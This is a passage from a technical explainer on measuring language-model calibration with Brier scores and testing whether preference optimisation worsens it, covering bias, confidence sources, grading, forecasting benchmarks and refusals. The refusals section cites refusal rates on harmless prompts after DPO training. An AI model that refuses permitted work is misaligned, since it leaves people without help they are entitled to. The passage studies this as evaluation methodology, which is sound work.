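Stephenson and colleagues tried this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with very few bins the sum of the usual three terms was up to 25% too high. They recommend adding the extra pieces to the resolution term, which then depends much less on the number of bins. Siegert's method of subtracting Brier scores counts them in the reliability term instead. Two papers can therefore correctly report different reliability terms for the same answers and bins.

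A tester can avoid bins by fitting a smooth or stepped curve that maps each confidence to an estimated accuracy. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* suggests isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as confidence rises. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates calibration error as the drop in score when each confidence is replaced by the estimate from a fitted curve, and the same approach works for the logarithmic score and other proper scores. The result still depends on the choice of curve, and a curve flexible enough to follow chance variation will exaggerate the error.

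### Small samples make calibration look worse

Like ECE, the reliability term is usually above 0 even for a perfectly calibrated model, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy don't cancel. For a group of nₖ answers from a calibrated model, the expected squared gap is qₖ(1 − qₖ)/nₖ, where qₖ here is the true chance of being right. Over all the groups, the expected reliability term is

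(1/n) × Σₖ qₖ(1 − qₖ)

With 200 answers spread evenly over ten confidence levels from 5% to 95%, the bias is about 0.008. Doubling the number of answers halves it, and doubling the number of bins roughly doubles it. With 842 answers over the same ten levels, it would be about 0.002. That is as large as the reliability terms that Ghosh and colleagues report for stated confidence and the probe, so the small difference between those two terms is weak evidence that one is better calibrated than the other.

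Xi and colleagues' results show how large the bias in ECE can be. Their probe had an ECE of 0.015 on 10,000 TriviaQA answers, but in ten random samples of 500 of those answers, the ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053. The Brier score was more stable. It is a simple average over answers, so small samples make it noisier but don't bias it.

Gruber and Buettner find that the upward bias in ECE is worst for well-calibrated models. In an audit by Xi and colleagues, the probe's ECE rose from 0.015 on 10,000 answers to 0.036 on one sample of 500, while the ECE of the badly calibrated stated confidence rose only from 0.178 to 0.191. A small test comparing a well-calibrated base model with an overconfident chat model would therefore tend to understate how much training had worsened calibration.

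Statisticians can remove most of the bias in the reliability term by estimating how much of each group's squared gap is due to chance and subtracting it. The estimate for a group is qₖ(1 − qₖ)/(nₖ − 1), with qₖ now the observed accuracy, so it needs at least two answers per group. The corrected term can be slightly negative. Ferro and Fricker (2012) show in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that the usual method also underestimates the uncertainty term and can overestimate or underestimate resolution. They prove that no decomposition can be completely unbiased, but their corrected version has smaller biases. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) adds approximate formulas for the sampling variance of each term, with or without the correction, which testers can use to calculate error bars.

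A tester can measure a change in calibration without bins if the model's confidences are adjusted so that no two different values become the same. Such an adjustment leaves resolution and uncertainty unchanged, so any change in the Brier score is a change in reliability. Gruber and Buettner recommend using the Brier score this way to judge methods that recalibrate a trained model. This doesn't work for comparing a model before and after preference optimisation, because the training can change the model's answers, which can change resolution and uncertainty as well as reliability.

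## How is a model's answer turned into a probability and a verdict?

Calculating a Brier score requires a confidence and an outcome for each claim. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most current benchmarks already supply what a tester needs to get both, because their questions have listed options, short answers or programs that a computer can check. Testers can get the confidence in several ways.

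Suppose a model is asked "Who was the third president of the United States?" and correctly answers "Thomas Jefferson". The table shows invented confidences that five methods might give for this answer.

| Source of confidence | What the tester needs | Confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option letter | Token probabilities | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Length-normalised probability of the answer | Token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.05 |
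| Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | Token probabilities and a second prompt | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Stated confidence | The text only | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Sampling agreement | The text of several answers | 0.40 | 0.36 |

Comparing the methods takes many answers, so the low score for stated confidence here doesn't make it the best.

### Reading confidence from token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Some companies don't give outsiders access to these probabilities.

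For a multiple-choice question, the tester labels the options with letters and looks up the probability the model gives each letter. Suppose Jefferson is option B, and the model gives 0.56 to B, 0.16 to A, 0.06 to C and 0.02 to D. The remaining 0.20 goes to other tokens, such as "The". Dividing B's 0.56 by the letters' total of 0.80 gives a confidence of 0.70 in B.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this method on Anthropic's base models. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, and five worked examples in the prompt improved calibration further. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse, and the model chose that option too rarely. The letter probabilities measure how likely the model rates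 one listed option relative to the others, and are weaker evidence of whether it would rate that option as correct on its own.

Rescaling can also hide a bad prompt. If the model gave a probability of only 0.0056 to B and 0.008 to all four letters together, B's confidence after rescaling would still be 0.70, even though the model would almost never have answered with a letter.

If there are no options, the tester can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Longer answers then get lower probabilities, so testers often take the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens:

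length-normalised probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Suppose the model gives "Thomas" a probability of 0.60 and then "Jefferson" 0.98, or "John" 0.20 and then "Adams" 0.99. Suppose also that in a full-sentence answer it gives the opening "The" 0.50 and every other filler token 0.99.

| Answer | Tokens | Product | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Jefferson | 2 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| John Adams | 2 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
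| The third president of the United States was Thomas Jefferson. | 11 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| The third president of the United States was John Adams. | 11 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

The filler words dilute the uncertainty about the name. Length-normalised confidence differs between Jefferson and Adams by about a third in the short answers, but by less than a tenth in the full sentences. A wrong answer to which the model assigns a low probability ends up with a confidence of 0.80. The length-normalised figure also isn't a true probability, since the confidences of the two short answers add up to 1.21 even though they can't both be right.

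A tester can avoid the filler problem by using only the tokens of the name, but the probability is still split among paraphrases the model might write, such as "Jefferson" or "President Jefferson". Kadavath and colleagues say this is why they don't expect calibrated probabilities unless the model sees the options first.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues avoided the paraphrase problem by asking the model a second question. They sampled an answer, put it in a new prompt as a proposed answer, and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. The model's probability for "(A)", which they call P(True), applies to the proposed answer however the model worded it.

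Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples helped, mostly by improving calibration rather than the ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped considerably on short-answer questions but less on programming and mathematics problems. Using both 20 examples and the sampled answers gave the best Brier score in every test.

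Those Brier scores did not always improve with model size, because the small models' programs almost always failed, so a small model could get a good score by giving every program a low P(True).

Another option is a trained classifier, like the probes discussed earlier. Kadavath and colleagues trained one that saw only the question. After training on trivia, it had a Brier score of 0.151 on new trivia questions but 0.431 on Lambada, the word-prediction test, which is much worse than always predicting 50%. Adding Lambada and two other tasks to the training data lowered the Lambada score to 0.108. The classifier's confidences are therefore more reliable when its training questions are similar to the test questions.

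### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence. This works with any model that produces text, and it measures something users see. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the results depend on how the tester phrases the request, and that benchmarks don't share a standard wording. A bad score may mean that the model has no information about which of its answers are wrong, or that it has this information but fails to express it.

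If the model expresses its confidence in words instead of numbers, the tester has to convert them into a probability. If "probably Thomas Jefferson" is correct, it gets a Brier score of 0.16 when the tester reads "probably" as 60%, and 0.04 when the tester reads it as 80%.

A base model with good token probabilities can still state poorly calibrated confidences, as a commenter on dynomight's post explained. Training on text teaches the model which number a writer is likely to put after "I am this sure", and that number will be well calibrated only if writers' numbers are. A model can therefore predict the text perfectly and still copy people's overconfidence.

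### Sampling agreement

A tester can also estimate a model's confidence by asking the same question several times and counting how often the model gives the same answer. In one of their prompts, Kadavath and colleagues list five candidate answers to the question about the third president: James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. If a model had given these answers, its confidence in Jefferson would be two out of five, or 40%.

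This method needs only the model's text output and can count "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" as the same answer. But it takes more computation, and a few samples give only a rough estimate. If a model names Jefferson 60% of the time, there is about a 32% chance that it will do so at most twice in five samples. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens.

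Sampling agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it has learned a common misconception, it may give the same false answer ten times out of ten. Agreement can also be low when every answer is right, because some questions have many right answers. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could give a different correct answer every time, and its agreement would be close to zero.

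In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) treat agreement among sampled answers as an estimate of the model's internal confidence and train the model to state a matching figure. They call this faithful calibration. A model that gives the same false answer in every sample and says it is 100% sure is perfectly faithful, but its Brier score on that question is 1.

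### Deciding whether the answer is right

Exact match, the strictest way to grade, accepts an answer only if its text is identical to a reference answer, so "Jefferson" fails if the reference is "Thomas Jefferson". Kadavath and colleagues graded trivia answers by comparing text and put ten example questions and answers in the prompt so the model would nearly always use the right format.

A list of aliases makes the comparison less strict by also accepting "Jefferson" or "T. Jefferson". No list covers every correct description, such as "the main author of the Declaration of Independence". Accepting any answer that contains an alias creates new errors, because "Jefferson Davis" and "John Adams, not Jefferson" would both pass.

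A tester can also have a second language model grade the answer, given the question and a reference answer. This judge can recognize a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference, but it may accept a wrong answer that sounds right. The risk is greater without a reference answer, because the judge may have learned the same misconception as the model it grades. The tester can estimate how often the judge accepts wrong answers by grading a random sample by hand.

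The effect of a grading error on the Brier score depends on the model's confidence. If the grader rejects a correct answer that the model gave with confidence p, the squared error for that answer changes from (1 − p)² to p², which adds 2p − 1. Accepting a wrong answer subtracts the same amount. At 50% confidence neither mistake changes the squared error, but at 90% each changes it by 0.8.

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to each of 100 answers and 90 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated.

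| Grader's mistakes | Answers marked correct | Brier score | Reliability term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 0.090 | 0 |
| Rejects 9 correct answers | 81 | 0.162 | 0.0081 |
| Accepts 5 wrong answers | 95 | 0.050 | 0.0025 |
| Both | 86 | 0.122 | 0.0016 |

A grader that is too strict makes the model look overconfident, while one that is too lenient makes it look underconfident and gives it a better Brier score than accurate grading would. When a grader makes both kinds of mistake, their effects partly cancel.

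Exact-match grading can distort comparisons before and after preference optimisation, because chat models tend to answer in sentences. If exact match accepted all of the base model's correct answers but rejected nine of the chat model's correct answers because of their wording, the Brier score would rise from 0.090 to 0.162. Preference optimisation would then seem to have damaged calibration, even if it had changed only the style of the answers.

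### Why a claim is uncertain

The model may lack a fact, such as who the third president was. More training or a search could supply it. This is the easiest kind of uncertainty to score, because the tester can look up the correct answer.

Other questions are ambiguous. "Who was president of the United States in 1801?" has two correct answers, because John Adams held office until 4 March, when Thomas Jefferson took over. A model that has learned this might split its probability evenly between them. If the answer key lists only Jefferson, the model's confidence of 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 whichever name it gives, the same as if it were guessing between two names. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that standard calibration measures don't distinguish ambiguity from ignorance, although the remedies differ. More training won't make the question less ambiguous, so the tester should reword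 it or accept both names.

Some claims, such as "Jefferson was a better president than Adams", have no agreed truth value, so there is no outcome to subtract from the confidence and the Brier score is undefined. A tester could ask 100 historians and record the majority view as the truth, but the score would then apply to a different claim, that most of those historians prefer Jefferson. A model that gives 50% to the original claim because the matter is contested would get a mediocre score for a reasonable answer. A reply of "I don't know" also has no truth value, so a tester has to decide in advance how to count it.

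Forecasting questions can become impossible to resolve as true or false after the forecaster has answered. Manifold cancelled some of the markets in dynomight's set, including one on whether X, formerly Twitter, would censor presidential candidates before the 2024 election. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) excludes questions that can't be resolved unambiguously. This is necessary because the score can't be computed without an outcome, but it limits the result to events with clear outcomes.

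### Forecasting events that haven't happened

A model may answer a factual question correctly because it saw the answer in training. That is fine in a test of knowledge, but it spoils a test of forecasting. A model asked in 2026 to forecast a 2024 election can get a nearly perfect Brier score by remembering the result. Questions about events that haven't happened yet avoid this problem, because no training data can contain the outcome.

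The alternative is backtesting, in which the model forecasts events that happened after the stated end of its training data. The forecasts can be scored at once, but the stated date may be wrong, and later stages of training can add newer information. Li and colleagues looked for signs of memorised answers in their Polymarket questions. The four Claude models scored 0.196 to 0.220 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.183 to 0.192 on those that resolved after mid-2025. If the models had relied heavily on memory, the older questions should have been easier. But the two sets contain different questions, so this is only weak evidence that memory didn't help.

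The best-known test on unresolved questions is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe it in *How well can large language models predict the future?* A new set of 500 yes-or-no questions comes out every two weeks. Half come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and a program generates the rest from regularly updated data, such as whether an inflation estimate will rise by a given date. The human comparison group consists of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments.

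Forecasters answer different questions at different times, so ForecastBench adjusts their Brier scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error, then adds a constant to return the result to the usual scale. The scores below include this adjustment.

| Date | Questions | Superforecasters | Leading AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
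| October 2025 | All | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| Spring 2026 | All | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi AI and Grok 4.20 Preview, tied) |
| August 2026 | Market only | 0.060 | 0.055 (Cassi AI) |

The spring figures come from *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, a post by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds that introduced the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. ForecastBench now publishes this index instead of Brier scores, so the August scores above were converted from index values of 75.6 and 76.6. The post called the index strictly proper, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake after a reader objected. For a single question, the index depends on the absolute gap between confidence and outcome, which rewards exaggerated confidence. It still ranks forecasters in the same order as their average Brier scores.

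In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. These systems can search for news and combine several models, so their scores don't show what one language model can do alone. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts used for comparison all date from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasting services, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

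Another weakness of the market questions is that forecasters see the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, Dominus (2026) found that the benchmark's own test models had a median index of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, equivalent to Brier scores of 0.235 and 0.102. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 0.085. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. A low Brier score on these questions may therefore show little about the model's own judgement.

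Other recent comparisons put the best AI systems close to the best people. Wilson (*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points. These points come from a head-to-head score and can't be converted to Brier scores. Alexander (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

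With real events, nobody can tell how much of a Brier score came from unavoidable uncertainty. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, solved this by asking about simulated worlds, including a city-building game and a model of an epidemic. They paused each simulation, gave 24 language models a written report of its state, and asked what would happen next. They ran the simulation forward 1,000 times with different random numbers to estimate the true probability, q. This let them score a forecast f by its excess Brier score, (f − q)², which leaves out the unavoidable part.

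In the city game, 17 of the 24 models beat a simple forecast based on how often the same events happened in other cities, but none beat a simple forecast in a strategy game about rival civilisations. All the models overestimated how likely rare events were in the city game, with average forecasts between 5% and 30% for events whose true probability averaged 1.5%. Most models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, so they might do better with more computation. Simulations give results immediately, and newly created ones can't have appeared in the training data, but success in a game may not carry over to real events.

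### Splitting a long answer into claims

An answer of several paragraphs is rarely entirely true or entirely false, so a tester first splits it into claims that make sense on their own, replacing words like "he" with names and leaving out greetings, advice and opinions. Each claim then needs its own confidence and verdict. For the confidence, the tester can ask the model for a P(True) or a stated confidence for each claim, or sample more answers and count how many support it.

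Suppose the model writes the following and is 90% confident in all of it: "Thomas Jefferson was the third president. He took office in 1801 and bought Louisiana from Spain." The United States actually bought Louisiana from France.

| How the tester splits the answer | True claims | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| One claim for the whole answer | 0 of 1 | 0.81 |
| Third president; took office in 1801; bought Louisiana from Spain | 2 of 3 | 0.28 |
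| Third president; took office in 1801; bought Louisiana; the seller was Spain | 3 of 4 | 0.21 |

Each row contains the same text with the same single error. Two testers can compare scores only if they split answers by the same rules. Liu and colleagues assign a confidence to each sentence, as a compromise between the effort of checking every claim and the vagueness of one figure for the whole answer. But a sentence can contain both true and false claims, as the second sentence here does.

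The average also treats all claims as equally important, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong drug dose. It doesn't penalize leaving out something important, and it rewards padding. If the model added ten obviously true claims at 99% confidence to the three-claim version, its Brier score would fall from 0.28 to 0.06 without improving the original answer.

Splitting an answer into claims can also remove the reasoning that connects them. If a tester reduces "Jefferson bought Louisiana because he wanted control of New Orleans" to the purchase alone, the claim about his motive goes unchecked. Similarly, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that scoring only a reasoning model's final answer misses confident mistakes in the earlier steps.

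Claims from the same answer are often right or wrong together. A model that confuses Jefferson with another president may get the dates, the party and the vice-president wrong. One hundred answers with 20 claims each therefore provide less evidence than 2,000 separate questions, and error bars that treat the claims as independent will be too narrow. A tester can correct for this by resampling whole answers instead of single claims when computing the error bars.

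## How should a test of the alignment tax be set up?

To measure what a model loses through preference optimisation, a tester should compare the model just before that stage with the same model just after it, on the same questions. Many comparisons instead use a base model and the released chat model. If those two differ in calibration, the cause could be SFT, preference optimisation, RLVR or some combination.

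### Choosing the checkpoints

Some developers publish checkpoints, the versions of a model saved after each stage of training. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested SFT, preference-optimised and final checkpoints from four families of open models on the same questions: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. Between the SFT and preference-optimised checkpoints, average confidence minus accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by 0.093. Comparing only base and final models could not have shown which stage this change occurred in. OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 share nearly the same recipe, so the four families are not independent evidence.

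The effect of preference optimisation may also depend on the training stages before it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) therefore trains each of its models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning), and all three stages with DPO either before or after GRPO. If DPO worsened calibration wherever it came in the sequence, a tester could be more confident that DPO was the cause.

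Any further training might change calibration, whether or not it uses preferences, so a test also needs a control. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with SFT and, separately, with DPO on the same data. SFT imitated the answers that DPO treated as preferred, so both versions saw the same good answers but learned from them differently. On mathematics and trivia, however, the rejected answer was always an empty string, so DPO only had to learn to favor an answer over no answer, which is very different from learning what people prefer.

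### Choosing the claims

A tester can score a model's confidence in its own answers or in a fixed list of claims. If the tester scores confidence in the model's own answers, the Brier score's uncertainty term, a(1 − a), depends on the model's accuracy, a. That term is largest when accuracy is 50%, so a model that gets fewer than half its answers right can improve its Brier score by getting more of them wrong.

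Suppose a model is right 50% of the time before preference optimisation and gives every answer 50% confidence. Afterwards, it is right 30% of the time and gives every answer 30% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated both times and has no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, which falls from 0.25 to 0.21. The score improved even though the model's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points.

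For an overconfident model, a loss of accuracy makes the score worse. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model with accuracy a and the same confidence q in every answer has a Brier score of q² + a(1 − 2q). If q is 90% and accuracy drops from 70% to 60%, the Brier score rises from 0.25 to 0.33 and the reliability term from 0.04 to 0.09. The model is less well calibrated because training lowered its accuracy and left its confidence unchanged.

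Both checkpoints should rate the same list of true and false claims. The share of true claims then depends only on the list, so the uncertainty term is the same for both, and any difference in their Brier scores comes from reliability or resolution. About half of the claims should be true. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that when 5% of outcomes are true, a constant forecast of 5% scores 0.0475, so even a perfect forecaster can do only slightly better.

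Multiple-choice questions provide such a list, because each option is a claim that is either right or wrong. The table shows three ways to score the model that fell from 50% to 30%, assuming each question has four options and the model splits its remaining probability evenly among the three it didn't choose.

| What the tester scores | Before (50% correct) | After (30% correct) | Apparent change |
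|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 0.250 | 0.210 | Better |
| Each option as a separate claim, averaged | 0.167 | 0.187 | Worse |
| All four options, summed (multi-class score) | 0.667 | 0.747 | Worse |

Both option-based scores register the damage. Over the separate claims, uncertainty stays at 0.1875 while resolution falls from 0.021 to 0.001.

Fixed claims also have a drawback, because they don't test what the model writes. After training, a model might still rate "Jefferson was the third president" as true but write "Adams" more often when asked who the third president was. A thorough test therefore uses both fixed claims, to find out whether training changed the model's judgement of the same statements, and the model's own answers, to find out how useful its confidence would be to a user.

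### Adjusting for accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose three ways to compare the calibration of models that differ in accuracy. A tester can keep only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong, reweight one model's right and wrong answers to match the other's accuracy, or have both models rate a shared pool containing each model's answers. They compared small models with large ones and reasoning modes with non-reasoning modes. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one of these adjustments changed which model had the lower ECE.

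Yang and colleagues recommend reweighting as the default, but it can make a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. For example, a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time will appear overconfident by 20 points if a tester reweights its answers to match another model's accuracy of 50%. Keeping only questions with matching outcomes can cause the same problem, because it also selects answers by whether they were right. The shared pool seems better for measuring a calibration tax because it is in effect a fixed list of claims. It can also reveal whether a model favours its own answers.

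Selecting by outcome can still be useful if the tester corrects for it. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, examine questions that one checkpoint gets right and another gets wrong, to see whether confidence changes along with knowledge. Exactly half of the answers in such a set are right, however accurate the checkpoints are overall. The paper therefore converts the two confidences p₁ and p₂ into

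p₁(1 − p₂) / Z and p₂(1 − p₁) / Z, where Z = p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

Confidences of 80% and 60% become 73% and 27%, the chances that each answer is right given that only one is. The correction assumes that the original confidences are calibrated and that, given those confidences, whether one answer is right doesn't change the chance that the other is.

Scoring only the questions where the checkpoints differed revealed a weakness in sampling agreement that the full set had hidden. For Marin 8B on quiz questions, sampling agreement had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set, close to the 0.890 of a confidence estimator trained on the checkpoints under test. On the questions where the checkpoints differed, sampling agreement scored 0.760 and the trained estimator 0.825.

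### Keeping the prompt and the confidence signal the same

It is hard to give a base model and a chat model the same test, because a base model needs worked examples in its prompt, while a chat model is designed to take a user's message. SFT and preference-optimised checkpoints accept the same chat format, which is another reason to compare those two. The tester should use several wordings and vary the order of multiple-choice options. Moon showed each multiple-choice question in four orders so that a habit of choosing A would not be mistaken for knowledge.

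The sampling temperature should also stay the same. Testers sometimes lower it to make results less noisy, but Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this can backfire. In one true-or-false example, setting the temperature to 0 triples the part of the variance that repeated sampling can't remove.

The test should use the same source of confidence for both checkpoints. Token probabilities and stated confidence may change by different amounts, or in opposite directions, so a tester who uses both should report them separately.

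For models that reason before answering, the result can also depend on when the tester measures confidence. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems by different methods. In the copy trained with rewards for correct answers, token-based confidence before any reasoning was worse than chance at predicting which problems the model would solve (average AUROC 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the original model). But its confidence over the finished reasoning was informative, since a majority vote among only the most confident 10% of its solutions raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%.

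### Which numbers to report

For each checkpoint, the tester should report six numbers:

- accuracy
- the share of questions answered
- the Brier score
- the reliability term
- the resolution term
- the Brier score after recalibration on held-out data

To recalibrate a checkpoint, the tester uses half of the questions to learn how each confidence level should change, then scores the other half. Each checkpoint needs its own recalibration. Recalibration can also make calibration slightly worse. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recalibrating the stated confidence of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct reduced ECE from 0.322 to 0.038 on TriviaQA, but raised an already low ECE from 0.014 to 0.019 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

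The next table shows how to read the results, using four possible outcomes of preference optimisation for model A from the earlier comparison. Before optimisation, model A gives 90% confidence to half its answers and 30% to the rest. The model answers every question, and the figures leave out sampling error.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Brier after recalibration | Kind of tax |
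|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | |
| After: confidences of 80% and 20%, both correct | 50% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | Accuracy only |
| After: confidences of 99% and 80%, same answers | 60% | 0.279 | 0.129 | 0.09 | 0.15 | Calibration, which relabelling can repair |
| After: 60% confidence in every answer | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | Resolution, which relabelling can't repair |
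| After: still 90% and 30%, but right only 80% and 20% of the time | 50% | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 | Accuracy and calibration |

The reliability term doesn't show whether a model has become overconfident or underconfident, so it helps to report average confidence too. ffrench-Constant and colleagues subtract accuracy from average confidence. On the model's own answers, resolution can't exceed a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, so a large change in accuracy can lower the maximum resolution. The tester should check whether any apparent loss of resolution also appears on the fixed claims.

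### Refusals and "I don't know"

Preference optimisation can change how often a model refuses, sometimes unpredictably. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), DPO lowered Qwen 7B's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 18.6% to 13.7%, while two DPO runs on a Llama model ended with rates of 29.5% and 74.8%. If the refusal rate changes, a tester who scores only the answered questions scores the checkpoints from before and after optimisation on different sets of questions.

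Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions. It gives 90% confidence on the 50 easy ones and gets 90% of them right. It gives 80% confidence on the 50 hard ones but gets 40% of them right. After preference optimisation it refuses 40 of the hard questions and otherwise behaves as before. The table compares five ways to score this change. Lower is better in every row except the last.

| Method | Before | After |
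|---|---|---|
| Brier score on answered questions | 0.245 | 0.142 |
| Brier score on questions both checkpoints answered | 0.142 | 0.142 |
| Brier score, counting a refusal as a random guess at 25% | 0.245 | 0.160 |
| Brier score when the prompt forces an answer | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Average points: 1 if right, −3 if wrong, 0 if refused | −0.40 | 0.16 |

Under the first method, the Brier score shows a large improvement, though the model's confidence in any given answer is the same as before. Scoring only the questions that both checkpoints answered avoids this error but discards most of the hard questions, where overconfidence was worst.

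ffrench-Constant and colleagues count refusals as guesses because leaving them out would flatter models that refuse the hardest questions. But a refusal then scores 0.1875 on average, and five of their 15 models scored worse than that overall. Those five could have improved their scores by refusing everything. Many of the refusals in this test came from models that declined to reproduce copyrighted text, which says little about whether they knew the answer.

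Xi and colleagues had a related problem with answers that lacked a readable confidence figure. One of their checks counts each missing figure as 0. A missing figure then adds no penalty if the answer is wrong and the maximum penalty of 1 if it is right, so a method scores better if its figures are missing mainly from wrong answers.

Asking for a confidence figure after a refusal doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) told 14 models to report a confidence of 0 if they had not answered. Depending on the model, between 7% and 80% of refusals came with a 0. Other refusals came with figures such as 0.95, which probably expressed confidence that refusing was right. The paper therefore leaves refusals out of its calibration measure.

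The choice of questions can also decide which system looks better. *MARO* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports. On the 90 answerable questions, two systems scored about 0.10 higher than a more cautious one. Over all 100 questions, the two scored slightly lower than the cautious system because it earned full credit for refusing the ten unanswerable questions, but this difference was not statistically significant. The cautious system also refused about a fifth of the answerable questions.

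Awarding points for right answers and deducting them for wrong ones measures whether refusing was worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t. The three-point penalty in the table corresponds to t = 75%. The result depends on the size of the penalty. With no penalty for errors, the same model's score would fall from 0.65 to 0.49, because it gives fewer right answers. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) suggests reporting the points for a range of penalties, alongside the share of refusals and the Brier score on answered questions.

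Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, instead gives "I don't know" a probability of its own. The score is

(p_correct − p_wrong) × (1 − p_don't-know)

Higher scores are better, and complete abstention scores 0. If two models both give 40% to the correct answer, one that puts 39% on "I don't know" scores 0.12, while one that puts nearly all the rest on wrong answers scores −0.19. The score rewards caution, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. A model that is 70% sure of one of two options has an expected score of 0.16 if it reports 70% and 30%, and 0.40 if it reports 100% for the likelier option. Burns designed the score to encourage trustworthy behaviour rather than accurate probabilities, and it would be a poor measure of lost calibration.

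The share of refusals also depends heavily on the prompt. Moon added a line telling models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", and average abstention rose from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points when the prompt raised the confidence required to answer from 50% to 90%, although the stricter requirement should have made models abstain more often. A change in refusals after preference optimisation may therefore be a change in how the model responds to one instruction.

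The best approach is to run the test twice, with a different prompt each time. The first prompt tells the model always to answer, as one of Moon's prompts does, and the calibration figures come from this run. The second lets the model decline, and this run gives the share of questions answered and the points. If a checkpoint still refuses some questions under the first prompt, the tester can compare only the questions both checkpoints answered and report how many questions were left out.

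### Error bars for a paired comparison

Questions that are hard for a model before preference optimisation are usually hard afterwards. Miller recommends using this by comparing checkpoints one question at a time. For each question, the tester subtracts the squared error before training from the squared error after it. The average of these differences is the change in the Brier score, and its standard error is

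SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and n is the number of questions. With s = 0.3 and 1,000 questions, the standard error is 0.0095 and the 95% interval is about ±0.019. A rise of 0.03 would be clear evidence of damage, but a rise of 0.01 would not.

If the squared errors at each checkpoint also have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation between checkpoints is 0.5, treating the checkpoints as unrelated samples would widen the interval to ±0.026. The standard error needs a further correction when questions are related. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

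The formula doesn't work for reliability and resolution, which aren't averages over questions. The tester can instead draw questions at random with replacement, recalculate both checkpoints' terms on the same draw, and repeat this a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives an interval for the change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds the check of comparing two sets of answers from the same model. If the test finds a difference there, the cause is noise or a flaw in the procedure.

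### Showing that a tax is small

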